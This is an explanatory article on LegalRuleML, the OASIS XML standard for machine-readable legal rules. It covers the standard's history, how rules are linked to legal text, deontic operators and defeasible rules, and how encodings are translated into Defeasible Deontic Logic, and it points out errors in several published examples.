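# LegalRuleML: the OASIS standard for machine-readable legal rules

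## What LegalRuleML is and how it connects rules to legal text

LegalRuleML is an XML language for writing legal rules so that computer programs can exchange and reason with them. OASIS, an international consortium that develops open technical standards, approved version 1.0 as an OASIS Standard on 30 August 2021. The language extends RuleML, a general XML language for if-then rules, with features particular to law: duties and permissions, exceptions, dates, jurisdictions, and links from each rule to the passage of law it expresses.

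XML labels the parts of a text with named tags, so that a program can tell a heading from a paragraph, or a date from a sum of money. Several parliaments and archives already publish legislation as XML. A program can search these files for every section that mentions a licence, or retrieve the wording of a section as it stood on a given day. But it cannot tell from the tags alone who must hold a licence, or what happens to a person who does not have one, because that information is still in the sentences. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) says that legislators, lawyers and business managers therefore have to compare and reuse the content of legal texts by hand. LegalRuleML is a language for writing that content a second time, as formal rules tied to the text. A person whom OASIS calls a legal knowledge engineer (an encoder, for short) reads the law, extracts the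 norms and puts them into logic.

### Text, concepts and rules

Monica Palmirani, who co-chairs the LegalRuleML committee, describes three layers in *LegalXML Methodology supporting DRL* (2024): the legal document in XML, a legal ontology, and logic rules.

For the text layer, Palmirani uses Akoma Ntoso, the OASIS XML standard for marking up the text and structure of legal documents. It grew out of a United Nations project for African parliaments that began in 2004, and its name means "linked hearts" in Akan, a West African language. Akoma Ntoso tags mark articles, paragraphs and references, and a naming convention gives each passage its own identifier. The markup does not alter the law, and the research project COHUBICOL notes in *Akoma Ntoso* that the official wording stays separate from the editorial work of marking it up.

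LegalRuleML does not include a legal ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of legal concepts and the relations between them. The committee put ontologies outside its scope, but each predicate in a rule can carry an IRI, a web-style address that refers to a concept in an external ontology. If two encoders link "infringer" to different concepts, any LegalRuleML program can read both of their rules, but the rules will have different meanings. Many of the IRIs in OASIS's own examples are placeholders that don't refer to any actual vocabulary.

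LegalRuleML supplies the rule layer and builds on RuleML, a family of languages. *A LegalRuleML specialisation for reporting obligations* (Palmirani, 2024) traces the rule and the atom (a basic statement such as "X engages in a credit activity") to the branch called Deliberation RuleML, and the elements for data and intervals to Reaction RuleML. LegalRuleML extends a third branch, Consumer RuleML, which combines the other two. Its legal additions include deontic operators, which mark a statement as obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless a contrary rule blocks them.

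LegalRuleML and Akoma Ntoso can be used independently. An encoder can link a LegalRuleML rule to an Akoma Ntoso identifier, a European Legislation Identifier (ELI), a case-law number or an ordinary web page. A parliament can publish everything in Akoma Ntoso without writing any formal rules.

### How the standard came about

OASIS sent its call for members to the LegalRuleML committee's mailing list on 14 December 2011. The charter, printed in OASIS's *Call for Participation*, scheduled the first meeting as a telephone call on 19 January 2012. Dee Schur of OASIS named Red Hat, Bell Helicopter and National ICT Australia among the early backers in *LegalRuleML open standard project begins at OASIS*.

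The charter promised drafts within six to ten months and pilot use cases within a year. The first public review draft came out nearly five years later, dated 28 October 2016 in OASIS's *XML Namespace Document for LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2016). The first Committee Specification, a stage below a full standard, is dated 8 May 2018 in the 2018 edition of the same document, and a second followed on 6 April 2020. In June 2021 the committee held a ballot on whether to put the text forward as a standard (OASIS, 2021). It had four voting members by then (Palmirani, Guido Governatori, Adam Wyner and Livio Robaldo), and all four voted yes.

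OASIS (2021) listed four statements of use in support of the proposal: one from Robaldo; one from Swansea University, together with the Scottish Government's Parliamentary Counsel Office and the University of Paris; one from Data61, part of Australia's national research organisation CSIRO; and one from CIRSFID, Palmirani's research centre at Bologna. Governatori worked at Data61 and Wyner had a Swansea address, so every statement came from a voting member or from an institution with ties to one. The statements are good evidence that the designers could use their own language, but rather weak evidence that anyone else could. After a public review over the summer, the proposal went to the wider OASIS membership, and Ensign (2021) announced nine consents and no objections.

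Palmirani and Governatori chaired the committee and edited the specification with Tara Athan, Harold Boley, Adrian Paschke and Wyner. Antonino Rotolo, also of Bologna, had a less visible part. The charter names him as one of its six proposers, but he is not an editor and does not appear in the specification's acknowledgements. His influence shows in the bibliography. He wrote a 2009 paper with Thomas Gordon and Governatori on what a rule language for law would need, and a 2005 paper with Governatori and Giovanni Sartor that OASIS cites where it treats dates as properties of a rule. He and five others also wrote a 2011 paper on LegalRuleML that predates the committee.

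### Tying a rule to its source

Suppose an encoder has written a rule that expresses Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The work of linking begins with an identifier for the passage. Palmirani gives the Akoma Ntoso one:

`/akn/eu/act/regulation/eu/2016-04-27/2016-679/!main#art_8`

From left to right, this names an EU act, a regulation, its date, its number, the main body of the document, and the article.

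The encoder then enters the passage's identifier once, near the top of the LegalRuleML file, and gives the passage a short internal name. Identifiers that are not web-style addresses, such as this one, go into a block called References, along with the name of their naming system. Web-style addresses, such as an ELI, go into a block called LegalSources. The rest of the file uses only the short name, so the encoder doesn't have to retype the long identifier and risk getting it wrong.

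An element called an Association makes the link. The one below joins two articles to two rules:

```
<lrml:Association>
  <lrml:appliesSource keyref="#art4"/>
  <lrml:appliesSource keyref="#art8"/>
  <lrml:toTarget keyref="#ruleA"/>
  <lrml:toTarget keyref="#ruleB"/>
</lrml:Association>
```

OASIS defines an Association as pairing every source with every target, so these few lines create four links. If rule B is based on Article 8 alone, the encoder has to write a separate Association for it. Associations allow many-to-many links because one paragraph of law often contains several rules, and one rule often draws on a definition in one article and a duty in another. A target can also be smaller than a rule, such as the "if" part or a single atom, and OASIS wants encoders to be able to link to individual words of the source where necessary.

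These links are easy to break without noticing. In Palmirani's 2024 study, one entry defines the European Commission under the key `euCommission`, but the entry that records who wrote the rules points to `euCommision`, which is missing an "s" and so matches no key. OASIS lists several conditions that a file must meet beyond its schemas (the formal grammars that a program uses to check a file). One is that no two elements share a key, but none requires every pointer to match an existing key.

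### Why the correspondence matters

Researchers in AI and law use the term "isomorphism" for a maintained correspondence between formal rules and passages of law. The committee takes the idea from a 1992 paper by Trevor Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen, and its founding charter listed a one-to-one match between rules and units of text among its aims. The finished standard loosens this to a match between collections of rules and units of text. Isomorphism still depends on how carefully the encoder works, because an Association that ties forty rules to a whole statute is valid LegalRuleML but of little use.

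The benefit of linking rules to legal text is clearest when the law changes. Palmirani gives the example of Article 48(3) of Directive 2006/43, an EU law on audits. The paragraph originally required a committee to adopt its rules of procedure. A March 2008 amendment replaced this with a requirement that the Commission review its own implementing powers and report on them by 31 December 2010, and at least every three years after that. If the rules are linked to the text, an encoder can look up those tied to Article 48(3), retire them and write new ones. Without links, the encoder has to search the whole rule set for anything that might have come from the old paragraph. OASIS acknowledges that there is usually no automatic way to carry a textual change over into the rules, so even with links, a person still has to notice the amendment and rewrite the rules.

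A lawyer who checks an encoding also needs the links, because only the text is legally binding. Comparing the passage with the rule makes some mistakes easy to see. Palmirani's study encodes Article 69a(1) of Directive 2011/61, which requires the Commission to submit a report *before* certain delegated acts enter into force. The formal rule has the entry into force as a condition and the report as the resulting duty. Read literally, the rule creates the duty once the acts are already in force. The XML is well formed and the link to the source is correct, so a program would not detect the error. A reader has to find it, and the paraphrase of the article that Palmirani placed inside the rule makes this quick.

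OASIS (2021) quoted Palmirani on the same advantages when it announced the standard: easier maintenance, and rules whose origin people can trace.

### Dates, jurisdiction and authority

A rule also needs a record of the period in which it counts as law. OASIS distinguishes three timelines for a norm: when it is in force, when it has its intended effect (efficacy), and when it applies. These can differ. For example, a statute may be in force for months before it takes effect. All three timelines describe the norm as a whole, so a deadline within it, such as the day by which a taxpayer must file a return, belongs in the rule itself.

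To attach a period, the encoder first records a date and gives it a key. A second element, the TemporalCharacteristic, specifies what happens on that date, such as the start of efficacy or the end of force. The encoder groups these characteristics into a block and uses an Association to link the block to rules or parts of rules. Many rules can share a block, so an encoder has to correct a wrong date only once.

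OASIS illustrates this with US copyright law. Section 504(c) of Title 17 of the US Code (17 USC 504) lets a copyright owner claim statutory damages, a sum within fixed limits, in place of actual damages and the infringer's profits. The court can go above the usual maximum if the infringement was wilful and below the usual minimum if the infringer had no reason to know. Congress has raised the amounts twice. OASIS gives the dates of the changes both in its prose and in a table, and they do not agree:

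| Usual range | Maximum if wilful | Minimum if unaware | Start, in OASIS's prose | Start, in OASIS's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 to $10,000 | $50,000 | $100 | 19 October 1976 | 19 October 1976 |
| $500 to $20,000 | $100,000 | $200 | 31 October 1988 | 1 March 1995 |
| $750 to $30,000 | $150,000 | $200 | 9 December 1999 | 1 February 2001 |

The dates might differ because the prose gives dates of entry into force and the table gives intervals of efficacy, but OASIS does not explain the gap. Any schema would accept both sets of dates, but they can lead to different results. For an infringement in June 1990, a program that used the prose dates would apply the range of $500 to $20,000, and one that used the table would apply $250 to $10,000.

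In the markup, the rule for the earliest period and its penalty both have keys that end in `tblock1`, the name of a time block. Each later period needs its own versions of the rule and penalty with the new figures. The old rules stay in the file, so a program can still calculate what an infringer owed under the original amounts.

Jurisdiction and authority work in much the same way. A jurisdiction can be a territory, such as the United States, a subject matter, or a set of institutions. OASIS gives the example of an executive order that binds only executive departments. An authority is a person or organisation with the power to create, endorse or enforce norms, in this case Congress. The Context element groups the source, time block, authority and jurisdiction, and lists the rules they apply to. This is useful when courts in two jurisdictions read the same passage differently, because each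 reading can have its own Context.

All of these entries are assertions by the encoder. In Palmirani's study, the metadata list the European Commission as the rules' author, although the encoding is part of an academic deliverable. LegalRuleML lets readers see what authority is claimed for a rule, but they have to check the claim themselves.

### The committee and official use in 2026

Version 1.0 has had no successor. The committee's charter provides for a maintenance mode once a standard is complete, with corrections but no new functions, and asks the committee to produce and vote on a minor revision at least once a year. In January 2026, more than four years after version 1.0 was approved, the committee's page, OASIS's *LegalRuleML TC*, listed no revisions or other specifications. The page also links to a repository for examples.

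The LegalRuleML committee still formally exists. OASIS listed Palmirani and Governatori as its chairs in April 2024, both by then at Bologna. But there are few signs of technical work. The newest public message in its online group appears to be OASIS's *Akoma Ntoso Version 3.1 Schemas* (2025), which is about Akoma Ntoso rather than LegalRuleML. The Akoma Ntoso committee is active, and opened a public review of a new specification in March 2026 with OASIS's *Public Review Open* (2026). In a budget request for 2026, Palmirani asked for $5,000 for that committee. The only item related to LegalRuleML was $500 towards a prize for doctoral students who work on either standard.

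The UK's National Archives converted its legislation to Akoma Ntoso in 2014, the Italian Senate has released its bills in the format since 2016, and the United Nations system adopted it for its own documents in 2017. By contrast, no government or parliament appears to publish its law in LegalRuleML. The Scottish drafting office, which writes legislation, took part in the Swansea statement of use, but that falls well short of publishing law in the format.

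The nearest thing to official use of LegalRuleML is Palmirani's 2024 study, which is on a European Commission website. It probably belongs to a project that the Commission ran with the universities of Bologna and Liège to standardise how EU law describes reporting duties, as part of an effort to cut reporting burdens by 25%. The study is a demonstration and is rough in places. In its version of the rules in RDF, a format for linking data across the web, the conclusion of the Article 69a rule no longer contains the obligation, only a statement about a report. The Commission's more recent work with Bologna concerns LEOS, its open-source editor for drafting legislation. *Hybrid AI to Enhance Legal Drafting with LEOS* (Palmirani, Corazza and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that suggests standard wording for reporting duties and annotates them in the EU's own profile of Akoma Ntoso.

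## Encoding one provision: duties, exceptions, penalties and disputed meanings

After linking a passage of law to a rule, an encoder still has to write the rule's content. OASIS shows how with section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which covers people who lend to consumers or arrange loans for them. The version OASIS quotes, from the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009* (2009), bars anyone from engaging in a credit activity without "a licence authorising the person to engage in the credit activity". The civil penalty is 2,000 penalty units (Australian law sets the dollar value of a unit separately). The criminal penalty is 200 units, two years' imprisonment, or both.

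### Definitions and duties

The encoder first decides whether the provision is constitutive or prescriptive. A constitutive rule defines a concept or status without prescribing conduct. For example, section 64 of the Act makes a person a "credit representative" if a licensee authorises them in writing to engage in credit activities on its behalf. A prescriptive rule has an obligation, prohibition, permission or right as its conclusion. Section 29 is prescriptive because it forbids conduct.

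In LegalRuleML, constitutive and prescriptive rules differ only in their conclusions. A constitutive rule cannot conclude with a duty, but either type can have one among its conditions. In OASIS's copyright example, a constitutive rule defines an infringer as somebody who used a work when forbidden to do so. OASIS's template for a constitutive rule mistakenly includes a placeholder for deontic formulas, such as duties, in the conclusion, just below the sentence that rules them out.

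Law has more than two kinds of norm. Prakken and Sartor (2015), in *Law and Logic*, distinguish a ban on smoking in schools from the norms that empower a city council to regulate smoking, determine which judge hears a dispute about it, or let police officers issue fines. OASIS holds that most such norms differ in content and not in logical form, so two types are enough. An encoder could write the council's power as a constitutive rule that a smoking rule is valid law if the council adopts it by the correct procedure.

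### Duties that people can break

The encoder then picks a deontic operator. OASIS writes [OBL] for an obligation, [FOR] for a prohibition and [PER] for a permission, and has a fourth operator for rights. A right gives one party a permission and implies duties on others that allow that party to exercise it.

If Ben, who has no licence, arranges a loan, the operator allows "it is forbidden that Ben arranges loans" and "Ben arranges loans" to both be true, and together they amount to a violation. If the prohibition were instead written as a plain statement that Ben does not engage in credit activities, the rule set would contain a statement and its negation. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program could then derive any conclusion. Prakken and Sartor use possible worlds to explain how the prohibition and the act can both be true. Something is obligatory if it is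 true in every ideal world, meaning one where everybody obeys the law, and the actual world may not be ideal.

In standard deontic logic, each operator can be defined in terms of the others. Forbidding an act is the same as obliging people not to do it, and an act is obligatory if its omission is not permitted. This logic has some odd results. For example, as Prakken and Sartor recount, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. Defenders of the logic reply that the second duty is not a new norm and only describes something that is true whenever a person complies with the first.

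Encoders can also specify the kind of duty more precisely. A person fulfils an achievement obligation by doing something once, such as paying a fine. A maintenance obligation, such as the ban on unlicensed credit, requires compliance the whole time it is in force. LegalRuleML does not define these subtypes, but an operator can link to an outside definition.

Each operator can also specify a Bearer, who has the duty or permission, and an AuxiliaryParty, to whom it relates. OASIS's markup for section 29 has neither. This does little harm in the prohibition, where only one person appears. But the criminal penalty contains an obligation written as `Imprisonment(x, 2 years)`, and it isn't clear whether the offender must go to prison or the state must put the offender there.

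Permissions can be weak or strong. A person has a weak permission to do anything that no norm forbids. A strong permission is one that the law states explicitly, usually as an exception. OASIS's example is a "U-turn permitted" sign at traffic lights where U-turns are generally illegal.

Section 29 can be encoded with either kind of permission. An encoder could write one rule that forbids credit activities to anyone without a licence, which leaves licence holders with a weak permission. OASIS instead writes a general prohibition and a strong permission for licence holders, which it regards as implied by the text. With this encoding, a program doesn't have to establish that Ben lacks a licence, because the prohibition applies to him unless somebody shows that he has one. However, the explicit permission can conflict with other prohibitions. For example, the Australian Securities and Investments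 Commission (ASIC), which regulates credit, can issue an order banning a person from credit activities. If that person still holds a licence, the permission conflicts with the ban, and the encoder has to add a statement that the ban prevails.

### Strength, exceptions and overrides

A rule's strength determines what it takes to defeat its conclusion:

| Strength | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
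| Strict rule | `A -> B` | If A is indisputable, so is B |
| Defeasible rule | `A => B` | If A holds, B holds unless there is reason to think otherwise |
| Defeater | `A ~> B` | If A holds, it blocks the opposite of B but does not establish B |

Most legal rules have exceptions, so they are defeasible. Defeaters are less common, but they might suit the defences in section 29. An employee, director or credit representative has a defence if they act for a licensed business and within its authority. The encoder could write this as a defeater, which would block the conclusion that the employee is forbidden to arrange loans but would not create a permission that the Act does not mention.

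A strength written inside a rule applies everywhere. Putting it in a Context instead limits it to that Context, so the same rule can be defeasible in one jurisdiction and strict in another.

In plain notation, OASIS's version of the main provision is:

```
ps1:  Person(x)     => [FOR] EngageCreditActivity(x)
ps2:  HasLicence(x) => [PER] EngageCreditActivity(x)
      ps2 > ps1
```

The last line is an override: the permission prevails over the prohibition when they conflict. An encoder could mark up the permission as follows, with comments that show where each choice goes:

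```
<lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="ps2">      <!-- type of rule -->
  <ruleml:Rule key=":licensed" closure="universal">
    <lrml:hasStrength>
      <lrml:DefeasibleStrength/>            <!-- strength -->
    </lrml:hasStrength>
    <ruleml:if>                             <!-- condition -->
      <ruleml:Atom>
        <ruleml:Rel iri=":hasLicence"/>
        <ruleml:Var>person</ruleml:Var>
      </ruleml:Atom>
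    </ruleml:if>
    <ruleml:then>
      <lrml:Permission>                     <!-- deontic operator -->
        <ruleml:Atom>
          <ruleml:Rel iri=":engageCreditActivity"/>
          <ruleml:Var>person</ruleml:Var>
        </ruleml:Atom>
      </lrml:Permission>
    </ruleml:then>
  </ruleml:Rule>
</lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>
```

Suppose Ana has a licence and Ben does not. Only the prohibition applies to Ben, so he must not engage in credit activities. Both rules apply to Ana, and their conclusions conflict. The override gives the permission priority, so she may engage in credit activities. Without the override, a program that reasons defeasibly would draw neither conclusion about Ana.

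The direction of the override is easy to get wrong. OASIS's prose gives the general statement precedence over the particular circumstances, which would forbid Ana to lend despite her licence. The permission overrides the prohibition in OASIS's notation and markup, and this is clearly what the Act means.

Under section 35 of the Act, a licence covers only the activities that its conditions specify, but `HasLicence(x)` doesn't mention any activity. If Ana's licence covers one kind of credit activity, the rules therefore permit her to engage in every other kind. The encoder can fix this by adding a second variable, for the activity, to both the licence and the conduct predicates. The rules also forbid a bank's loan officer to arrange loans without a personal licence, because OASIS leaves out the defences. OASIS presents the example as a fragment, so the omission is presumably deliberate, but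 nothing in the markup shows that anything is missing.

### Why overrides are explicit

A program could, in principle, determine automatically which rule prevails. Lawyers have long followed the maxim *lex specialis*, under which the more specific rule prevails. Formally, a rule is more specific than another if its conditions include all of the other rule's conditions and at least one more.

OASIS's main objection, taken from a 1997 paper by Prakken and Sartor, is that specificity is only one of several legal principles for resolving conflicts. Under *lex superior* the rule from the higher authority prevails, and under *lex posterior* the later rule does. A specific article in a local council's regulations may therefore lose to a broad constitutional norm. Prakken concentrated on specificity in a first version of his theory of legal argument in 1991, before he applied a more general framework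 to law.

In the credit example, the permission's only condition is that x has a licence, and the prohibition's only condition is that x is a person. Neither condition includes the other, so a program comparing them would find neither rule more specific. For the program to rank the permission as more specific, it would need the information that every licence holder is a person, or the encoder would have to repeat the general rule's conditions in every exception.

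Another option is to give each rule a numerical weight and let the heavier rule prevail. Governatori has shown that an encoder can always convert weights into a list of preferences between rules, but cannot convert every list of preferences into weights. For example, if rule A prevails over rule B and rule B over rule C, then under weights A must also prevail over C, even if the law has not settled which of those two prevails.

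Explicit overrides avoid these problems, but they leave the legal judgement to the encoder. Prakken and Sartor wanted preferences between rules to be open to argument, so that a lawyer could dispute whether the later or the higher rule should prevail in a given case. OASIS's Override names the two rules but gives no reason or condition for the ranking.

### Penalties for breaking the rule

LegalRuleML keeps a penalty separate from the duty whose violation triggers it. A PenaltyStatement contains the sanction, and a ReparationStatement links the sanction to a prescriptive rule. This follows the structure of many laws and contracts, where one clause sets the penalty for breaches of several others. OASIS writes two penalties for section 29, and links both to the prohibition:

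```
civil:     [OBL] PayCivilUnits(x, 2000)

criminal:  [OBL] PayCriminalUnits(x, 200),
           [OBL] Imprisonment(x, 2 years),
           [OBL] PayPenaltyUnitsPlusImprisonment(x, 200, 2 years)
```

The criminal penalty is a suborder list, an ordered list of duties in which each applies only if all earlier ones were violated. Governatori and Rotolo introduced the idea in a 2006 paper on the logic of violations, and Governatori combined it with defeasible rules to represent business contracts. In a lease, for example, the tenant must pay the rent by the first of the month. A tenant who doesn't must pay it with a late fee by the tenth. A tenant who also misses that deadline must not stay in the flat, and if the tenant stays anyway, the landlord may go to court. A permission such as the landlord's has to come last because nobody can violate it, so anything after it would never apply.

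The list is wrong for section 29. Under the Act, the court can choose any of the three penalties from the start. In the encoding, if Ben breaks the law, he must first pay 200 units. If he pays, the list ends there and he cannot go to prison. He must serve two years in prison only if he does not pay, and the combined penalty applies only if he has neither paid nor served the two years.

The amounts have a similar problem, because OASIS writes those in section 29 as fixed sums when they are presumably maximums. ASIC's *Credit licensee offences prohibited dealings and unlawful authorisations* describes the figures for related offences under the same Act as maximum penalties.

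No schema would reject this markup. A schema can check that a suborder list contains deontic formulas, but not whether the law ranks them, which depends on what an English sentence means. The example also passed the standard's public review. It is in a part of the specification that does not bind users, so it does not change the definition of a suborder list. But people learn a language from its examples, and an encoder who copied this one would misstate every penalty of the form "a fine, imprisonment, or both".

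It seems better to replace the list with two permissions whose bearer is the court, one to impose a fine of up to 200 units and one to impose up to two years' imprisonment. The court could then use either or both. An encoder could instead use a single obligation to pay the fine or serve the sentence. Logical "or" includes the case of both, but Ben could comply just by paying, so the offender, not the court, would choose the penalty.

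The penalties have since changed. According to the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), by October 2024 the civil penalty was 5,000 units and the criminal penalty was two years' imprisonment, with no mention of a fine or of "both". As with the copyright damages, the encoder would add new penalty statements and keep the old ones.

### Rival readings of one sentence

OASIS illustrates a disputed meaning with case 18/96 of the Bologna Tribunal's Imola section, which Governatori analysed in 1997. An Italian law of 1990 gave freelancers a maternity benefit of one third (80% of five-twelfths) of the income "earned and reported for tax purposes" two years before the year of application. But under the tax law of the time, people reported their income the year after they earned it.

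With `i` for an income and `y` for the year of application, the three readings are:

```
literal:     earned(i, y-2), reported(i, y-2) => [OBL] PayBenefit(i/3, y)
freelancer:  earned(i, y-2)                   => [OBL] PayBenefit(i/3, y)
employer:    reported(i, y-2)                 => [OBL] PayBenefit(i/3, y)
```

In each rule the employer is the bearer of the obligation and the freelancer is the auxiliary party. Suppose that a freelancer applied in 1998, having earned 30 million lire in 1995 and 36 million in 1996:

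| Reading | Income that counts | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | None | None |
| Freelancer's | Earned in 1996, reported in 1997 | 12 million lire |
| Employer's | Earned in 1995, reported in 1996 | 10 million lire |

The literal rule never applies, because no income is both earned and reported in the same year. Nobody would receive the benefit, which cannot be what the legislature intended. Italian law requires interpreters to consider the lawmaker's intention as well as the proper meaning of the words. The judge adopted the freelancer's reading.

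The result depends on treating each year's income as separate. If an encoder identified an income only by its amount, a freelancer who earned 30 million lire in both 1995 and 1996 would satisfy the literal rule by accident, because the amount she reported in 1996 would match the amount she earned that year.

Prakken and Sartor discuss a simpler kind of ambiguity, in a job notice addressed to people with "a degree in economics and in law". The "and" could require both degrees or accept either. The legal theorist Layman Allen proposed rewriting such sentences with explicit logical connectives, which would resolve this ambiguity. Connectives would not help in the Bologna case, where the parties disagreed over whether the phrase about the second year applies to the earning of income or to its reporting. With AND, no income would count, and with OR, two different incomes would count.

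OASIS encodes the timing in the tax law as a strict, constitutive rule that income earned in one year *is* reported in the next. But reporting income is a duty, and some people break it. As a result, under the freelancer's rule as written, a person who hid her 1996 income from the tax authority would still receive a benefit based on it, although the law refers to reported income. An encoder could instead write the tax rule as an obligation and add a condition to the freelancer's rule that she reported the income in the following year.

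An override cannot settle which party's reading applies, because overrides resolve contradictions between conclusions, and a duty to pay 12 million lire does not contradict a duty to pay 10 million. If both rules were active, the employer would owe 22 million.

LegalRuleML therefore has an element called Alternatives, which lists mutually exclusive encodings of the same law. Each alternative can be a single rule or a set of rules. In the Bologna example the list contains all three readings, and one Context specifies that any Context may select at most one of them. Another Context, with the key `adjudication`, selects the freelancer's reading and links it to information about the judgment. A program that processes this Context generates only the freelancer's rule. The other two readings remain in the file, and further Contexts record who proposed each of the three.

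OASIS designed Alternatives to record interpretations but not how people arrive at them. The file shows that the judge preferred the freelancer's reading, but a lawyer has to read the judgment to find out why.

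## Turning the markup into conclusions

Drawing conclusions from a LegalRuleML file requires a reasoner, a program that derives conclusions from rules and facts. An encoder who has finished the rules for section 29 would need one to find out whether Ben, who arranges loans without a licence, is breaking the law. OASIS does not supply or prescribe a reasoner, because it designed LegalRuleML to be independent of any particular logic. The encoder therefore has to translate the file into a language that a reasoner can run.

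### What conformance covers

A file conforms to the standard if it is well-formed XML, has the right top-level element, is valid against at least one of the schemas, and meets a few other technical conditions, such as unique keys. None of these conditions concerns the law, so a file with the faulty penalties for section 29 can meet them all.

Conformance also doesn't settle which conclusions a program should draw from the rules. A program conforms if it "handles" conforming files, but OASIS doesn't define "handles". An editor that only displays rules might qualify, and so might two reasoners that draw opposite conclusions from the same file. The specification describes how a program should reason with conflicting rules, but in a part that does not bind users.

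### How Defeasible Deontic Logic reaches a conclusion

Defeasible Deontic Logic (DDL) is a natural target for a translation, because it has defeasible rules, deontic operators and overrides, as LegalRuleML does. It builds on defeasible logic, whose proof procedure Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, describe. A statement holds if it is a given fact. Otherwise, the program has to prove it:

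1. Find a strict or defeasible rule that concludes the statement and whose conditions all hold.
2. Gather every rule that concludes the opposite.
3. Discard each opposing rule that has a condition the program can refute.
4. For each opposing rule that remains, find an applicable rule for the statement that overrides it.

If any opposing rule survives, the proof fails. Different rules can defeat different opponents, so no single rule has to defeat them all.

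Lam and Hashmi's example comes from a contract for the sale of computer servers:

```
r1: SpecialOrder(x)    => not Discount(x)
r2: PremiumCustomer(x) => Discount(x)
r3: Promotion(x)       => not Discount(x)
    r3 > r2,  r2 > r1
```

Suppose a premium customer places a special order for goods that are not in a promotion. To prove that the customer gets a discount, the program starts from r2, whose condition holds. The opposing rules are r1 and r3. The program discards r3 because there is no promotion. The condition of r1 holds, but r2 overrides it, so the customer gets the discount. If the goods were in a promotion, r3 would apply and override r2, and the program would conclude that the customer gets no discount.

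The procedure is fast because its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. But it doesn't check whether the rules match the contract. Clause 3.2 of the contract puts a 5% surcharge on special orders, whereas under r1 they get no discount, so the program will get the price wrong even though it applies r1 correctly.

DDL applies the same steps to duties and permissions, and writes a prohibition as an obligation not to do something.

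### Translating LegalRuleML into DDL

Guido Governatori, Monica Palmirani and Muhammad Asif presented a translator from LegalRuleML to DDL at the NLL2FR workshop in December 2025 (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language into Formal Representations*, 2025). The translator's output runs on answer set programming (ASP), a rule language with fast general-purpose solvers. Governatori has argued that ASP's own way of resolving conflicts is unsuitable for norms, so the DDL software uses ASP only to carry out DDL's proof procedure.

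The translator accepts only part of LegalRuleML. A rule's conditions can be a list joined by "and". Each item can be a plain or negated atom, a duty or permission, or several of these joined by "or", but nesting can go no deeper. The conclusion can be one statement or several joined by "and", and a prescriptive rule can also conclude with a suborder list. Governatori, Palmirani and Asif consider this enough for most legal norms, based on experience. They leave out rights, source links and other metadata. They describe rule strengths and overrides but do not show how the translator converts either.

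Constitutive rules become `constitutiveRule` in the output. Rules that impose duties become `prescriptiveRule`, and rules that grant permissions become `permissiveRule`, even though LegalRuleML classes both as prescriptive statements. Each rule's conditions go into a separate `body` entry with the same label as the rule.

Variables take more work to translate, because an ASP solver replaces each variable with every individual it could stand for. The translator therefore adds a category for each variable, such as `personID` for `person`. A rule about persons and convictions then applies to every pairing of a listed person with a listed conviction.

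A suborder list of n duties becomes one prescriptive rule, for the first duty, and n−1 compensation rules. The authors give the example of an offender who must pay a fine, or failing that do community service, or failing that go to prison. With three duties, the translator's template gives one prescriptive rule and two compensation rules:

```
prescriptiveRule(r, pay_fine).
compensate(r, pay_fine, do_community_service, 1).
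compensate(r, do_community_service, do_imprisonment, 2).
```

Each compensation rule specifies a duty, the duty that follows if the offender violates it, and the step's place in the chain. The example has no deadlines, so someone has to enter the failure to pay as a fact. The translator also cannot check whether a ranking is legally correct, and it would convert OASIS's faulty list for section 29 the same way as a correct one.

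### A spent conviction, from markup to output

The longer example is Australia's spent convictions scheme, in Part VIIC of the Crimes Act 1914. Under the scheme, people don't have to disclose less serious convictions after a waiting period, which is five years if the person was dealt with as a minor and ten years otherwise. Under section 85ZM(2)(b), a conviction is spent if the waiting period has ended and the person either was not sentenced to imprisonment or was sentenced to no more than 30 months.

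This is a constitutive rule, because it defines a status. In outline, with the atoms in plain notation, the markup is:

```
<lrml:ConstitutiveStatement>
  <ruleml:Rule key="r_85ZM_2b">
    <ruleml:if>
      <ruleml:And>
        <ruleml:Or>
          not SentencedToImprisonment(person, conviction)
          ImprisonmentLess30Months(person, conviction)
        </ruleml:Or>
        waitingPeriodEnded(conviction, person)
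      </ruleml:And>
    </ruleml:if>
    <ruleml:then>
      convictionIsSpent(conviction, person)
    </ruleml:then>
  </ruleml:Rule>
</lrml:ConstitutiveStatement>
```

The translator replaces the "or" with a new statement, `disjunction_1`, and writes two auxiliary rules that each establish it. Without the variable categories, the output amounts to this:

```
r_85ZM_2b:   disjunction_1, waitingPeriodEnded => convictionIsSpent
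r_85ZM_aux1: not sentencedToImprisonment       => disjunction_1
r_85ZM_aux2: imprisonmentLess30Months          => disjunction_1
```

To run the rules, the user adds the facts of a case. John was born on 1 January 2000 and convicted of shoplifting on 10 October 2017, and he was not sentenced to imprisonment. The date of the query is 18 November 2024. The reasoner derives that John was a minor, that five years have passed, that the waiting period has ended, that the conviction is spent, and that he may decline to disclose the conviction or the charge.

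The last result does not follow from the rules in the paper. The only rule there that permits non-disclosure, for section 85ZP(1)(a), requires a pardon or a wrongful conviction, and John has neither. The paper presumably omits a separate rule for spent convictions.

The printed code has other errors. The conditions of the second auxiliary rule are labelled as belonging to the first, so the second has none. In defeasible logic a rule without conditions always applies, so if the software follows this, even a ten-year sentence would count as spent once the waiting period ended. One rule concludes `convictionIsSpent`, but the output lists `spentConviction`, which a program treats as unrelated. The printed markup for section 85ZM also lacks a closing tag. Any XML program would reject the missing tag, but the mislabelled conditions would run and give wrong answers.

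Typing errors aside, the encoding also departs from the Act. The five-year period depends on whether the person was *dealt with* as a minor, but the facts contain only John's date of birth. If a court had dealt with him as an adult at 17, his waiting period would last until October 2027. The name `ImprisonmentLess30Months` suggests that a sentence of exactly 30 months would not qualify, although under the Act it does.

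Governatori, Palmirani and Asif report no tests of the translator beyond these examples. The evaluation they propose for future work would measure efficiency, not legal accuracy.

### Other translators

Lam and Hashmi had already built a translator from LegalRuleML into a similar logic. Governatori and his co-authors point out that this translator has no variables, so someone encoding rules would need to write a separate copy of each rule for every person it might apply to.

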